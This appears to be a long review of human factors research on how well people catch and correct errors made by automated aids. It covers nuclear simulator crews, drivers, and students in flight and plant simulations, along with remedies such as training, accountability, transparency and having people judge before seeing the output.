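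The average of −.29 for situation awareness therefore combines measures of what people knew with measures of what they did, and gives no separate estimate of whether people follow more wrong advice at higher degrees of automation. Combining them also weakens the explanation that people handle failures badly because they have lost awareness, since some of the evidence for lost awareness consists of badly handled failures. Sarter and Schroeder's finding about wrong displays does not appear under either heading, and their experiment contributes only a value of +1 for routine performance.

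The figure on return to manual control is therefore the wrong one for the retail employee's case, because the software that leaves out the charger is still running and produces a report that looks complete. That figure would apply if the refund software stopped working. The employee would then have to write reports by hand and might have become slower at it.

### Evidence from experienced operators

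Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning looked closely at the other four. Only two of these clearly tested professionals on work resembling their own. One used air traffic controllers, and the other, by Sarter and Schroeder, used airline pilots. Of the remaining two, one used military personnel who were not experts in the task, and the other used active-duty personnel whose expertise partly overlapped with a task set in an imagined future.

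The four experiments show no consistent trade-off. Their taus for routine performance are −.82, 0, 0 and 1, and none of the three that measured situation awareness found a significant relationship. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured return to manual control, and its tau was 0. The meta-analysis reported that participants' experience did not alter the trade-off, but one value for return to manual control is far too little to test this.

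Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed a procedure to test the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. The test took about half an hour and required 16 pilot valves to open and close. One failed and left a relief valve stuck open, so the crew had to close another valve to block it. A plant disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the pressure relief system into use again, and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve each time.

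Higher degrees of automation did not significantly change the crews' workload or how they handled the fault. Their situation awareness improved, contrary to what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex systems should be cautious about predictions based on simple tasks.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the effect, mainly because the valve had failed rather than the support system. They argued that a working system for managing faults might well help people more as its degree of automation rises. In a proper test, the support system would have disappeared, recommended wrong steps or failed to report a critical condition. The Canadian and Norwegian pair later explained that the stuck valve had prevented the automated procedure from continuing, so the crews lost some of its help. That makes the case less clear-cut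 than Wickens and colleagues suggested, but the system never gave wrong advice or broke down completely.

Wickens and colleagues also disputed the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the experimenters compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open, and may have learned its importance in training rather than by following events. The experimenters replied that the same fault had recurred throughout the scenario, and that the meta-analysis had also included very indirect signs of awareness. Both sides therefore used imperfect measures, and it remains unclear whether the crews knew more about the plant's current state at higher degrees of automation.

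The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves seem to have classified its results in different ways. A table in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides on their nuclear studies, lists the performance result under routine performance, but the published article treats it as performance during a failure.

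The slides also report that operators had more difficulty with the procedures, by their own ratings, as automation increased. The degree of automation accounted for about a fifth of the variation in those ratings. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight because the questions covered exactly the problems that the lumberjack effect predicts. The experimenters countered that operators might simply dislike the new system or be unused to it. The ratings are a reason to look for a drop in performance, but they cannot show that crews handled the fault worse.

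The experiment involved only eight crews, so it could have missed a real negative effect. The experimenters later added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They calculated the larger analysis's statistical power as .94, meaning it had a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This answers much of the objection about sample size, but the extra data still don't show how crews cope when the support system itself fails, rather than a valve.

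Two other nuclear studies in the slides also found no harm from automation, but both have weaknesses. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did not affect performance during failures. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedures. In the other, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. Experts reviewed 17 events in which operators had probably lost track of the process, and Jamieson and Skraaning report that the expected decline in performance did not occur. The study was exploratory and examined high automation but did not compare several controlled levels of it.

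Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how relevant the effect is to complex workplaces. The nuclear studies give designers reason not to assume that more automation puts trained crews at a disadvantage, but they do not show that such crews would cope just as well if a highly automated aid broke down or misled them.

### What is an automation failure?

The argument over the stuck valve became a wider debate in 2024, when the experimenters behind the nuclear study proposed a taxonomy of the ways in which automation fails. They drew on several airline accidents, and 15 commentaries followed. The taxonomy distinguishes:

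- elementary failures, in which the automation loses a function, for example because it has no power or an instrument has iced up;
- systemic failures, in which the automation may work as intended but in conditions for which nobody designed it, or may hide a fault elsewhere in the system;
- interaction breakdowns, in which people cannot see what the automation is doing, for example because it has entered an unexpected mode.

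Problems such as accidentally switching off an autopilot or training pilots badly form a separate group.

Bainbridge had already described how automation can hide a fault. If a valve leaks slowly, an automatic controller may keep compensating for the loss, so the readings stay normal until it no longer can. The operator then takes over a plant already in serious trouble. In an experiment where a working aid suddenly goes blank, people get a much clearer signal and take over a process that is in better condition.

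Van Paassen and colleagues argued in their commentary that operators care about what the automation does for them, so they see any loss of support or wrong behaviour as a failure, however engineers classify it. Sebok and Wickens had proposed a similarly broad definition in 2017 that included any unexpected behaviour by the automation. Under such a definition, a procedure system that halts at a stuck valve might count as a failed aid.

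A broad definition of automation failure describes accidents better but makes the lumberjack effect harder to test. If every bad outcome counts as an automation failure, two experiments on failure can have almost nothing in common. The taxonomy was designed to have enough categories to cover real accidents, and clear enough limits for researchers to agree on what an experiment had tested. Endsley objected that there was no evidence that the categories affect people differently. This is a fair criticism of using the taxonomy to predict behaviour, and work on the taxonomy now includes simulator studies of how operators respond to systemic failures.

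Loft, another commentator, criticised the usual experimental practice, which he had followed himself, of giving participants a fixed number of automation failures at random points. Participants can then learn how often the automation fails but not when. In the aviation and defence settings he had observed, reliability depended on circumstances, and people learned to anticipate failures. An experienced operator may therefore cope better than a student in a laboratory, at least with familiar kinds of failure.

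None of the 15 commentaries defended the failures typically used in experiments as realistic. Kanaan and Donmez used the new taxonomy to classify 93 studies of vehicle automation. They found that 82 covered interaction breakdowns, mostly similar situations in which the driver had to take over, and only two covered systemic failures.

### Drivers of partly automated cars

Studies of driving provide newer evidence about what people do while automation is working. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, 19 conducted on roads and 22 in simulators. All the studies compared manual driving with a system that controls steering and speed but requires the driver to stay alert and ready to take over.

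Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as using a phone, when the system was on. Their mental workload did not differ significantly from that in manual driving. The studies had measured workload in several ways, including questionnaires, heart rate and reaction times to occasional signals. Earlier studies had disagreed about workload. Some found that it was higher with automation, and one explanation is that supervising a machine for a long time is demanding.

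Vasta and Biondi's results support Bainbridge's concern about attention. However, they excluded studies that examined only takeovers, and they compared manual driving with a single degree of automation, so their results do not show whether drivers handled failures worse or whether a higher degree of automation would have increased the risk. A driver who looks away more often is less likely to see a hazard that the car has missed. How much this matters depends on how often the car misses hazards and how quickly the driver looks back.

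## How often do people catch a wrong automated output?

Someone who looks away from an automated system can still catch its errors if they look back soon enough and understand what they see. Experimenters have planted errors in an automated aid to measure how often people catch them. Participants caught about a quarter of the errors in some conditions and more than 80 percent in others, although the evidence was always on the screen or available with one click.

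### Missed faults, wrong instructions and a false diagnosis

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a simplified flight simulation. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, while an automatic system monitored four temperature and pressure meters. When a pointer drifted from its normal position, the system was supposed to show a red light and correct the fault. Sometimes it did not, and the green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

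Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For one group, the monitor detected the same number in every block, 14 for half the group and 9 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. After the fourth block, the second group caught more than 80 percent of the faults the monitor missed. The group with the constant monitor caught far fewer, and the difference was significant in every block but the first.

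An aid can also give wrong instructions. Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment with 80 students on another simplified flight task. They tracked a target, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

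Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a version of the simulated life-support plant from Bahner and colleagues' experiment. Three groups of 14 engineering students had an aid that diagnosed faults, and a fourth group of 14 worked without one. The first group's aid only gave a diagnosis, the second group's also recommended actions, and the third group's carried out the actions once the student approved. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students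 without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

| Experiment | People who had the aid | How the aid erred | Evidence within reach | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | 24 adults in two groups | Missed 2 or 7 of 16 faults per block | Four meters, always visible | Over 80% after the fourth block if reliability varied, far fewer if it was constant |
| Skitka, silent aid | 40 students | Did not announce 6 of 100 events | Gauges and a map, always visible | 59% (97% without the aid) |
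| Skitka, wrong instruction | The same 40 students | Gave 6 wrong instructions in 100 events | Gauges and a map, always visible | 35% |
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 students | Gave a false diagnosis for the last of 14 faults | Readings, one click each | 26% |
| Manzey and colleagues | 42 students | Gave a false diagnosis after 18 correct ones | Readings, one click each | 57% (93% without an aid) |

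The rows differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what makes people catch errors. Even on versions of the same plant task, the share of students who followed a false diagnosis was 21 percent in one earlier study and about 75 percent in another, according to Manzey and colleagues. Comparisons within an experiment are more informative. The groups without an aid are especially useful because they show that people could find these errors, and usually did, without a machine's help.

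The degree of automation made no significant difference to how many students followed the false diagnosis. Six of 14 followed it with the simplest aid, seven with the second and five with the most automated. With such small groups, the study could have missed a moderate effect. By contrast, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found that wrong advice in a command-and-control task did the most harm when the aid recommended one specific decision.

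Most of these participants were students with a few hours of training, but professionals also follow wrong aids. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. According to Manzey and colleagues, the wrong displays in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment did harm mainly because pilots followed them even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted the display.

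A similar pattern appears in air traffic control tasks, where people must spot aircraft on course to come too close together. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found that, compared with manual work, participants were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

### Attention moves elsewhere

Complacency, which means checking a system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant, can build up gradually. After an aid gives several correct outputs, its user comes to trust it and checks a little less. While the aid stays right, the user saves effort and nothing bad happens, which encourages them to check even less. Manzey and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing feedback loop, along with an opposing loop in which experiencing a failure lowers trust and makes people check more.

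A second experiment examined both loops in 88 engineering students. Some students received a false diagnosis at the start. All the students then worked through either 5 or 20 faults before the critical false diagnosis at the end. Failures affected the students more than a run of correct diagnoses did, which fits earlier findings that a single failure can considerably reduce trust.

The opposing loop depends on the user noticing the failure. If a retail employee approves a refund report without seeing that the charger is missing, it feels the same as approving a correct one. The error may even increase the employee's confidence in the software.

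Parasuraman and colleagues offered a related explanation for the difference between the constant and the changing monitor, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. A person forms a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and later encounters of the same kind reinforce that view. People would therefore be more likely to form a fixed view of a monitor that behaves the same way in every block, even if it misses many faults, than of one that changes every ten minutes. The experiment supports this prediction but did not measure the participants' views, so it cannot confirm the explanation.

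Other tasks also affect whether people catch failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, and that changes in the automation's reliability then made no difference. People could therefore see the drifting pointers, but they missed them when they also had to track a target and pump fuel.

The instructions probably contributed to this neglect. The experimenters told participants that monitoring would be automated and that they should focus on the other two tasks, but also that they had to supervise the automation because it was not completely reliable. Some of the neglect may have come from reasonably following the first instruction. Many employers give the same mixed message when they introduce software to save staff time but ask staff to check everything it produces.

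People check less when checking takes more effort. In the life-support plant, students could verify some diagnoses with two readings, but for the hardest they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. They completed 98 percent of the necessary steps for the easiest diagnoses and 91 percent for the hardest. Students with the most automated aid skipped the most steps on the hard diagnoses. They usually looked at the readings but left out the interventions, perhaps because the aid normally did all of that work for them.

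This group also accepted diagnoses faster, sending the correct repair order after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 seconds in the other two aided groups. All three groups received the same diagnosis. Lorenz and colleagues had earlier found the opposite on a similar task, where people with the most automated aid spent more time checking. The aid in that study acted automatically after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it. Approving quickly therefore saved no time, and operators could use the interval to look at the readings.

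### When the output outweighs the evidence

Someone may also check the evidence, find that it contradicts the automated output, and accept the output anyway. This is automation bias in the narrow sense of giving an output more weight than the other evidence justifies. Mosier and colleagues use the term more broadly, for errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information. Their definition includes people who never look at the other evidence.

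The broad definition of automation bias overlaps with complacency. Manzey and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds, drawing on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. In one, a person has the contradictory information but decides to trust the aid. In the other, a person follows the aid without checking, which they regard as the direct counterpart of complacency in monitoring. On this view, a complacent operator who misses a drifting pointer and an employee who approves an unread report have both stopped paying attention to the evidence. Their errors look different because the first machine gave no signal and the second made a proposal.

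In the earlier plant experiments, reduced attention explained most commission errors, as students who followed a false diagnosis had generally not checked it properly. In the 2012 experiment, however, only seven of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong.

A rule that makes employees open the customer's request before they approve a report could help those who would otherwise skip that step, but it would do nothing for those who already open the request and still approve a wrong report.

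### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues examined the time students spent on each reading for signs that the 11 who checked everything had noticed the contradiction but trusted the aid anyway. While the aid was right, the students who later caught the false diagnosis and those who later followed it spent similar amounts of time per reading. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down, as people would if they had noticed something that did not fit, while those who followed the false diagnosis kept to their usual pace.

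A student who had noticed the contradiction and tried to explain it away would probably have slowed down as well. Manzey and colleagues therefore suspected a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people go through the routine of checking but no longer take in what they look at. They thought the students were unlikely to have misunderstood the readings, because all of them had passed a test on identifying faults and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis.

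Viewing times are indirect evidence, however, because a student could have glanced at a number, misread it and moved on at the normal pace. The second experiment therefore stopped the simulation immediately after each student accepted or rejected the false diagnosis. The students then had to state what the aid had proposed, which readings they had looked at and how the critical readings related to each other.

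The answers distinguished three explanations. Students who left out a necessary reading had checked incompletely. Those who opened all the readings but could not report what they showed had looked at the information without taking it in. Those who could report the contradiction but still followed the aid had discounted the evidence. Manzey and colleagues concluded that commission errors can arise in all three ways.

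Pilots, like students, can look at information without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight management system's mode and still made an error about the mode. Another study they cite found that expert pilots gave more attention to the relevant cues when a failure was present, and that more attention was associated with more accurate decisions.

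If a shop logs which requests its employees open, it can prove that a request was not checked, but not that anyone took in what was on the screen.

### Rare errors

The more reliable a machine is, the less often people see it fail. Suppose refund software makes one mistake in 1,000 reports and an employee handles 20 reports a day. The employee will see an error about once every 50 working days. On the other days, careful reading finds no errors, so the self-reinforcing loop can operate for weeks. Researchers expect people to miss rare errors more often because people are slower to notice what they do not expect.

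Parasuraman and colleagues found no such effect within the range they tested. Participants had two faults to catch in ten minutes with the better constant monitor and seven with the worse one, but detection did not differ significantly. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that the monitor's consistency mattered more than its average reliability. But if the groups were of equal size, only about six people used each monitor, and even two faults in ten minutes is far from rare.

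In every experiment in the table, the aid was wrong far more often than once in 1,000 cases. In the 2012 experiment, one of 19 diagnoses was false, and Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events. The participants had also heard shortly beforehand that the aid could be wrong. Employees who use a very reliable system for months might therefore catch a smaller share of errors than the students did. But employees know their work better and may learn which cases the software tends to get wrong. The experiments cannot show which influence is stronger.

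### How reliable must an aid be?

An aid can be worth having even if people miss many of its errors, because it prevents some of their own. Skitka's students responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events with the aid and 83.68 without it, because the aid helped more on the events it handled correctly than it hurt on the others.

Below some level of reliability, the harm must outweigh the benefit. Let g be the gain in correct responses when the aid is right, and l the loss when it is wrong, both compared with working unaided. If f is the share of events on which the aid is wrong, the gain and the loss cancel out when

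g × (1 − f) = l × f, so f = g / (g + l).

On the 88 events for which Skitka's aid gave correct guidance, students with the aid responded correctly 94 percent of the time and students without it 82 percent, a gain of about 13 percentage points. On the other 12 events, the rates calculated from the totals are 47 percent with the aid and 99 percent without it, a loss of about 52 points. At these rates, the aid would have to be right on more than about 80 percent of events for the gain to outweigh the loss.

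The experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives nearly the same break-even failure rate. Students with an aid sent the right repair order for almost all the faults it diagnosed correctly, compared with 91 percent in the manual group. For the fault it diagnosed incorrectly, the figures were at most 57 percent with the aid and 93 percent without it. With a gain of 9 points when the diagnosis is right and a loss of 36 when it is wrong, the aid would stop being useful at around one wrong diagnosis in five.

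The two estimates agree partly by luck, because the second rests on a single false diagnosis. Both calculations assume that people would treat a less reliable aid the same way. If people checked it more carefully, they would lose less when it failed, and a poorer aid could still be useful. The calculations also count every event equally, although one missed fire warning may do more harm than a hundred slow responses.

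The threshold also depends on how well people do alone. In both experiments, unaided students were right more than 80 percent of the time, so an aid could improve their accuracy only slightly. A pilot who can hardly sense ice on the wings has more to gain from an imperfect display. So no single reliability figure can separate useful aids from harmful ones in every kind of work.

### False alarms and misses

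Two aids that are right equally often can affect people differently if one raises false alarms and the other misses problems. People who get frequent false alarms learn to ignore the alarm, even when it is genuine. People who experience misses have no reason to doubt an alarm when it sounds, but they have a reason to look for problems while it is silent. Researchers call responding to an alarm "compliance" and not acting while it is silent "reliance".

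False alarms can outnumber genuine ones even if the alarm rarely makes a mistake. Suppose one refund report in 1,000 contains a serious error, and a checking program flags 99 percent of the wrong reports and 1 percent of the correct ones. Out of 100,000 reports, it flags 99 of the 100 wrong ones and 999 of the 99,900 correct ones, so only about 9 percent of its warnings are genuine. An employee who dismisses every warning will be right about 91 percent of the time but will let every serious error through. Raising the program's threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the program would then miss more errors.

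The students in Skitka's study caught 59 percent of the events that the automated aid failed to announce, but resisted only 35 percent of its wrong instructions. The scoring exaggerates this difference somewhat, because any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, counted as noticing it.

People's estimates of an aid's reliability are a poor guide to how they use it. The aid in Skitka's study announced 94 percent of events, and 94 percent of its instructions were correct. The students underestimated both figures, at about 82 percent, yet followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

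### Can it be rational to check less?

A person who does not check every output may simply be using their time well. Suppose one refund report in 200 is wrong and a wrong report costs the shop £20. Even a perfect check would save an average of 10p per report, which is less than the wage for a minute of careful reading. An employee who skims such reports is not complacent in the researchers' sense, because errors are too rare and cost too little to justify closer reading.

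Some of the participants' behaviour fits this defence. In the plant experiment, students looked at fewer readings over time, but they dropped useful readings rather than necessary ones and kept up more than 90 percent of the necessary checks. Manzey and colleagues regard this as an efficient way of sampling information. People can also rely on an aid too little. In the experiments in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, people and automation together mostly did worse than the automation alone. Those participants would have made fewer errors if they had accepted its advice more often.

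But the defence holds only if people who check less gain something in return. In the flight simulation, participants with the constant monitor missed more faults than those with the changing monitor, yet they tracked the target and managed the fuel no better. Skitka's students with the aid were also no better at tracking than those without it. Any attention freed by neglecting the gauges did not measurably improve tracking, although experiments this small could have missed a small gain.

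The students' own estimates are also hard to reconcile with a rational choice. Someone who thinks almost one instruction in five is wrong, and has an accurate gauge in view, has good reason to glance at it before obeying. The students gave these estimates at the end, though, and may have trusted the aid more at the beginning. The 11 students who opened every reading and still followed the false diagnosis fit that explanation even less well, because they spent time checking and got no benefit from it.

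People who try to match their checking to the risk need to know how often the machine is wrong, but they learn this partly by checking. An employee who skims reports finds few errors and may conclude that there are few to find. Skimming may have been reasonable at first, but if an update made the software worse, the employee might never notice. A sensible policy of checking less therefore needs an estimate of the error rate that does not depend on that employee's checks.

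### Errors with a known answer

The experimenters planted the errors and knew the right answers, so they could calculate how many errors people caught. The participants could find those answers too. Skitka's students had instruments they knew to be accurate, and a few readings were enough to disprove the false diagnosis in the life-support plant. The drifting pointers were clearly visible, though only for ten seconds.

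A workplace seldom knows how often its employees catch a wrong automated output. A shop can count the wrong refund reports that employees send back, but not those that nobody noticed, so it cannot tell what share its employees catch. To estimate that share, it could plant some reports with a missing charger and count how many come back. This would be harder with reports whose tone is too cold, since staff might disagree about which those were.

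## What helps people catch and correct errors?

An organisation can try to improve oversight by training people differently, holding them responsible, leaving them more of the work or giving them more information about the machine. Each remedy acts on only some of the four steps of oversight (detection, diagnosis, prognosis and compensation). Practising flying by hand, for example, helps a pilot cope after the autopilot fails, but does not by itself help the pilot notice the failure.

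The remedies also serve different aims. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three, in increasing order of difficulty: taking over when the machine fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, where the person and the machine do better together than either does alone. Synergy requires people to leave correct outputs alone as well as correct wrong ones.

### Rejecting more or judging better

People who become more suspicious of a machine will reject more of its wrong outputs, but also more of its right ones. Researchers therefore separate a person's general tendency to reject from their sensitivity, which is how well they tell wrong outputs from right ones. A common measure of sensitivity is

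d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of wrong outputs that the person rejects, F is the share of right outputs that they reject, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve (0 for 50 percent, about 1.28 for 90 percent).

Suppose an employee rejects 40 percent of wrong refund reports and 10 percent of right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.03. After a stern memo from the manager, the employee rejects 60 percent of wrong reports and 22 percent of right ones. The employee now catches more errors, but d′ is still 1.03. If the employee had rejected 60 percent of wrong reports and still only 10 percent of right ones, d′ would have risen to 1.53.

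These two outcomes look the same in an experiment that counts only the errors people catch. A combined score can also mislead. Many studies of AI advice measure "appropriate reliance", which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), this score rose from 61.8 percent when people saw only the AI's overall advice to 66.9 percent when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. The score rose because people followed the AI more often, not because they got better at distinguishing correct advice from flawed advice. The AI was right in 75 percent of the trials, so anyone who accepted all its advice would have scored 75 percent.

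### Practising with a faulty machine

Training can include failures of the automation. In the training for Bahner and colleagues' plant experiment, ten faults occurred, and the aid missed two of them for half the students. The students had to record every fault they noticed. After each of three 20-minute units, the experimenter told them how well they had done.

Practice with missed alarms improves detection, at least at first. While the aid was silent, the students who had experienced misses in training checked about 19 readings a minute, while those who had only been warned about them checked 14. Far fewer of the trained students overlooked the first fault that the aid later failed to report. The advantage had disappeared by the next missed alarm, when 18 percent of the trained students and 22 percent of the others overlooked the fault. One miss during the experiment had apparently taught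 the others about as much as the training. They could learn from it because a neglected fault eventually drives the plant out of range.

The training did not affect how students treated diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60 percent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and they followed the false diagnosis about equally often. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues describe, had the opposite result. Students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at more readings while the aid was silent. Training therefore needs to include every kind of error the machine makes. An employee who has practised on reports with missing items may still overlook an invented item.

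In the plant, students who caught the false diagnosis had looked at 89 percent of the relevant readings over the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent among those who followed it. But more thorough checking does not guarantee that people catch more errors, and the careful students may also have been better at the task in other ways.

A simpler kind of training only tells people about the errors they are likely to make. Skitka tested this in a second experiment, with 144 students on the simplified flight task. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others learned that they must. A third group also had to check, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them.

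| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Share resisted |
|---|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 | 36% |
| "You must check" | 3.31 | 45% |
| "You must check", plus a lesson on the two errors | 2.59 | 57% |

Only the lesson made a significant difference. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, but this had no effect. Nothing reduced omission errors, perhaps because being told to check each instruction doesn't prompt people to look for problems when the aid gives no instruction. Skitka did not report whether students who had the lesson also ignored more of the correct instructions, so the lesson may have made them more suspicious of all instructions rather than better at spotting wrong ones.

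Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Students who had the lesson still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, but the reduction would still be useful to a manager.

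### Accountability and a second person

Accountability is supposed to give people a reason to look for errors and act on those they find. Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in their flight scenarios and found no significant effect on performance. In a post hoc analysis, they found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

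Similarly, students in Skitka's first experiment who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. These findings are correlations, which may arise because conscientious people both feel responsible and check carefully. They do not show that an employer can make staff feel responsible by telling them they are accountable, and service employees may respond differently from pilots.

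Another weakness of asking people to justify their decisions is that they may misremember the evidence. Pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues were prone to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. An employee who has to explain an approval might sincerely recall a line about the charger that was not in the report.

Many organisations add a second person to catch errors. In Skitka's second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The co-pilot had to help monitor the instruments and also do multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, the students missed 31 percent of the events that the automated aid did not announce. If two people each missed that share independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time. But Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals for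 either omission or commission errors.

One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites an experiment on spotting brief flashes on a screen, in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. So a second approver may add little if each employee knows the other is also checking.

### Leaving people more of the work

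A designer can automate the analysis and leave the choice of action to the person. This mainly helps people judge consequences and respond to them, because making the choices keeps them in practice. The evidence that automating the choice itself is a critical boundary is limited, and it concerns taking over after a breakdown. It does not show that people catch more wrong outputs when they still make the choices, and Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect on this.

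*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which 400 people used AI advice to answer logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate numbers from images. One version of the advice carried a permanent disclaimer, another highlighted words about which the AI was uncertain, and a third implied an answer without stating it, so people had to take the last step themselves. All three reduced overreliance (accepting wrong advice) in at least some settings, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting the AI's advice.

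Showing people an AI's full solution can work better than leaving a gap for them to fill. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews research on such interventions, reports that people relied least on wrong answers when they saw the full solution, more when they saw part of it, and most when they saw no explanation. One possible reason is that a full solution contains more steps in which to find a mistake.

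Another approach is to return the whole task to the person from time to time. This is a form of adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during operation. Manual work helps with compensation by maintaining the person's skills. It may also help with detection, because someone who has just controlled a process knows how it was behaving. Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators might control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical.

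The flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, part of the research on adaptive automation, gives only indirect support for periods of manual work. Participants caught more faults when the automated monitor's reliability varied, but they never took over the monitoring themselves. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose that organisations rotate the people who oversee AI agents and preserve their skills in the underlying work, but they did not test these proposals.

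A shop could apply the idea by having employees write one refund report in 20 themselves. They would keep reading requests closely and noticing which details belong in a report. The shop would lose some of the time the software saves and would have to accept any errors employees make in their own reports.

### Showing what the automation is doing

Engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. In computer networks, a transparent system works so smoothly that its users never notice it, while in human factors research, it lets people see what it is doing and why. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that the automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX was transparent in the networking sense, and that emails between its developers and the regulator show this was deliberate.

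Transparency in the human factors sense should help with detection and diagnosis. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested it in three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, crews performed better with displays that showed the automation working on individual parts of the plant, such as controllers, interlocks and protection systems. The benefits did not recur in the third experiment, in which automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing.

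Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent. The cause of the difference is unclear, because the third experiment changed both the type of automation and where crews saw its activity. Crews may find a controller's state easy to take in next to the valve it controls, while a procedure's progress on a separate screen gives them one more thing to monitor. Alternatively, procedures may be hard to follow wherever they are displayed.

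Results from military research are also uneven. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the most prominent model of transparency, which specifies the information an automated agent should give people to maintain their situation awareness. Performance sometimes improved, as expected under the model, but not always. Some tests found small gains in situation awareness and one found none. The tests also implemented the model differently, so a poor result could be due to a particular display rather than the model itself.

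For AI advice, the nearest equivalent is an explanation. Explanations can make people accept a recommendation more readily even when it is wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. This suggests that good explanations work by making the evidence easy to reach. Consistent with this, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people who answered questions together with AI systems, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12 percent.

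For a refund report, that might mean linking each sentence to the line of the customer's request it came from. An employee could then quickly spot an invented detail, because its link would not lead to any line in the request. If the report failed to mention a missing charger, the links would not reveal the omission. To show such gaps, the software would also have to mark the lines of the request that it did not use.

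### Judging first

Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An organisation can hide the system's output until the person has recorded a judgement. This affects diagnosis, because the person has to interpret the evidence without knowing the system's answer. Hiding the output is one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which interrupt people's tendency to accept a system's output without thinking.

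*AI Watchdog* reports that forcing techniques have reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing techniques failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They did particularly badly with participants who scored low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

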